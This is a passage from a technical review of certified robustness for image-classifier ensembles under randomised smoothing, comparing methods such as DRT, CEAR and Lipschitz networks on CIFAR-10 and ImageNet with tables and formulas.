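| 1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 43.6 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 80.2 | 65.4 | 50.4 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 80.4 | 67.4 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
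| 50 | 80.4 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 38.8 |

At a radius of 0.75, the first two extra networks add 8 points of certified accuracy, the next two add 2.2, and the last 45 together add 2. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, but the gain from ensembling is reliable. At a radius of 0.5, ten ensembles of five networks each had a mean certified accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 43.7% for 50 single networks, and the standard deviation between training runs was below one point.

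Averaging several networks helps less when each network is better trained. Consistency training penalises a network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image, so it already reduces the variance that averaging would remove. With this method, going from one ResNet-20 to five raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 only from 55.6% to 57.6%. On ImageNet, three ResNet-50s trained this way with $\sigma = 1$ certified 28.6% of images at a radius of 2, compared with 24.4% for the best single one.

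The paper also includes the equal-size comparison that many ensemble papers leave out. With training on noisy images alone, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s had a certified accuracy of 49.6% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 45.6% for a single ResNet-110, although the ensemble has only 47% as many weights. With consistency training, five ResNet-20s (79% as many weights) and one ResNet-110 had nearly the same certified accuracy. The ResNet-110 is a rather weak baseline here, since it was only two points better than one ResNet-20 at a radius of 0.5 and worse at 0.25. A wider network would be a harder test.

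The ensemble also does better at equal computation. Ten ResNet-110s with 100,000 noisy copies need as many passes as one ResNet-110 with a million. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 1, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 29.8%, while the single network's rose only from 22.0% to 22.4% when it went from 100,000 copies to a million. Adding networks raises the class frequency itself, while adding copies only makes the estimate of it more precise.

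The rule for combining the sub-networks' outputs matters less for certified accuracy than for accuracy under attack. With an ensemble of ten ResNet-110s, averaging logits gave a certified accuracy of 55.4% at a radius of 0.5, averaging probabilities gave 55.2%, and majority voting gave 53.2%.

The paper's main result is a gain of 5% to 21% in average certified radius, a common measure that averages the certified radii over all test images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the ensemble paper, later showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large and that it rises mainly with progress on easy images, so certified accuracy at a fixed radius is safer for comparisons.

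### Gradient diversity and confidence margins

Horváth and colleagues rely on differences that arise by chance between training runs. In the same year Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked which properties a designer should train for. Let $m$ be the averaged margin against a given wrong class at the original image, $g$ its gradient, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast the gradients of the sub-networks' scores can change. If the ensemble is right at the image, it withstands every change up to ℓ2 length $r$ when, for every wrong class,

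$$\|g\|_2 \le \frac{m}{r} - \beta r,$$

and it can withstand them all only if

$$\|g\|_2 \le \frac{m}{r} + \beta r.$$

For linear models, $\beta$ is zero and both conditions reduce to the ℓ2 version of the earlier linear example, $m - r\|g\|_2 \ge 0$. Suppose instead that $\beta = 0.5$, with $m = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$. The ensemble is provably robust if $\|g\|_2$ is below 0.95 and provably not robust if it is above 1.45. Between these values, the conditions don't determine whether it is robust.

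Yang, Li and colleagues give conditions for a certifiably robust ensemble that require the *averaged* gradient of the sub-networks to be short relative to the confidence margin. Opposing gradients can achieve this, but so can identical sub-networks whose gradients are all short. Their conclusion that diverse gradients and large confidence margins are necessary and sufficient is therefore a little too strong.

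Ordinary networks have such a large $\beta$ that the first condition proves almost nothing. Averaging the scores over Gaussian noise brings $\beta$ down to at most $2/\sigma^2$, but the condition can still only hold for radii up to about $0.7\sigma$, because the margin between two probabilities is at most 1. The smoothing formula reaches $3.8\sigma$. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design the training, then certify the trained ensemble with ordinary randomised smoothing.

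Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of sub-networks that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of the two sub-networks' margin gradients, which falls if the gradients point in opposing directions or shrink. The second rises as the two margins get smaller. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one ResNet-110 and for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of three, using the best $\sigma$ for each radius. SmoothAdv is adversarial training adapted to smoothed classifiers.

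| Model | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noisy images | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Three networks | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Three networks with DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Three networks | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Three networks with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

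Yang, Li and colleagues call the gain from a plain ensemble marginal, usually under two points. But their figures show about six points at radii of 0.5 and 1 for networks trained on noisy images, which agrees with Horváth and colleagues. DRT helps most at large radii, where it more than doubles the accuracy of a single network trained on noisy images. Most of that gain comes from the gradient penalty. At these radii, DRT also certified 6 to 10 points more than the diversity terms of ADP and GAL, adapted to the same setting.

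On ImageNet, DRT raised the certified accuracy of three ResNet-50s trained on noisy images from 21.6% to 24.2% at a radius of 2. At radius 0, it lowered their accuracy from 58.2% to 52.2%, which is below the single network's 57.2%. The single networks in these comparisons have a third of the ensemble's weights.

### Certified accuracy against attack-measured accuracy

Certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, Saligrama and Leclerc's eight adversarially trained ResNet-18s kept 73% accuracy under PGD, whereas the best DRT ensemble has a certified accuracy of 60.2%. The gap may come partly from robustness that cannot be proved by smoothing and partly from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

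The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is larger for ℓ∞. Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 guarantees, which researchers usually convert to ℓ∞. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that this simple conversion has given state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, because a perturbation that changes every input value by 8/255 has that ℓ2 length. The best DRT ensemble has a certified accuracy of 24.1% at a radius of 1.75. Adversarially trained ensembles of much smaller networks keep about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

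At the smaller limit of 0.01 the required radius is 0.55, and the same kind of ensemble has a certified accuracy between 50.5% (at radius 0.75) and 60.2% (at radius 0.5). Eight DVERGE sub-networks with averaged logits kept 60.5% accuracy at that limit under the strongest attack. The proved accuracy is therefore about as high as the best accuracy measured under attack for diversity training, but the certified ensemble's natural accuracy is about 20 points lower.

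Some certificates apply to ℓ∞ directly. If each of a network's scores changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, its margin shrinks by at most 2 per unit, so half the margin is a guaranteed radius. An average of such networks has the same property, so the certificate also holds for the ensemble. By the margin inequality, the ensemble's radius is at least the mean of the sub-networks' radii. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) builds an ensemble from networks of this type, which are hard to train.

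Smoothing is also slow. On one graphics card, Horváth and colleagues needed 4.1 hours to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with one ResNet-110 and 41 hours with ten. At that rate the full test set would take ten networks 34 days. They reduced this with two changes:

- If the tester fixes the radius in advance, the procedure can start with 100 copies and go on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the result is still in doubt.
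- If the first five networks agree on a noisy copy, the other five need not run.

Together these made certification 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25 and 10 times faster at 0.75, with the same certified accuracy. Certifying ten networks this way can take less time than certifying one in the standard way. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with calculation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* and report nearly a tenfold saving per image.

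Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification, but running 100 copies through ten networks still takes 1,000 passes per image. The classifier also abstains more often with fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker can force abstentions even inside the certified radius by pushing the class frequencies close to a tie.

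### Certified ensembles and single networks in 2026

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, June 2026), one of the newest certified ensembles, trains five networks with different amounts of noise, on softened labels from a teacher network. It combines their outputs using either a geometric median, which a minority of extreme outputs cannot move far, or an average that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% for a single ResNet-110, 46% for the older ensemble method from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, and 51% for the best CEAR variant.

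Much of this gain comes from the low baseline. Horváth and colleagues' single ResNet-110 reached a certified accuracy of 45.6% with the same noise, and averaging ten such networks raised this to 55.4%. CEAR's resistance to attack is even harder to judge, because the attacks on it targeted one sub-network at a time and never the whole ensemble. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, attacks succeeded on 97% of images against the single network and 46% against CEAR.

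Methods without an ensemble have since moved ahead at small radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with 90.1% natural accuracy. The best DRT ensembles from 2021 reach 70.4%, 60.2% and 39.5% at the same radii. The newer method starts from a pretrained network, so extra training data may account for part of its lead. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is even higher than the 73% that Saligrama and Leclerc's ensemble kept under PGD at that radius.

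The old ensembles still compare well at some larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. DRT ensembles reached 50.5% and up to 39.8% in the same settings, but with much lower natural accuracy.

Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their scores can change, can be certified without sampling. Their certificate takes a single pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, and holds with certainty instead of with 99.9% confidence. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one such design to between one and two billion weights and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points on ImageNet at a radius of 1. A smoothed ensemble needs tens of thousands of passes through every sub-network, so it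 must have some advantage over Lipschitz networks to be worth the extra computation.

On ImageNet the strongest certificates come from denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its classifiers this way. Using an ensemble of denoisers can also help. Horváth and colleagues put four older denoisers in front of one ordinary ResNet-110 and raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 36.8% to 45.8%. Diffusion models remove noise far better than those denoisers, so they probably leave less variance for an ensemble to average away.
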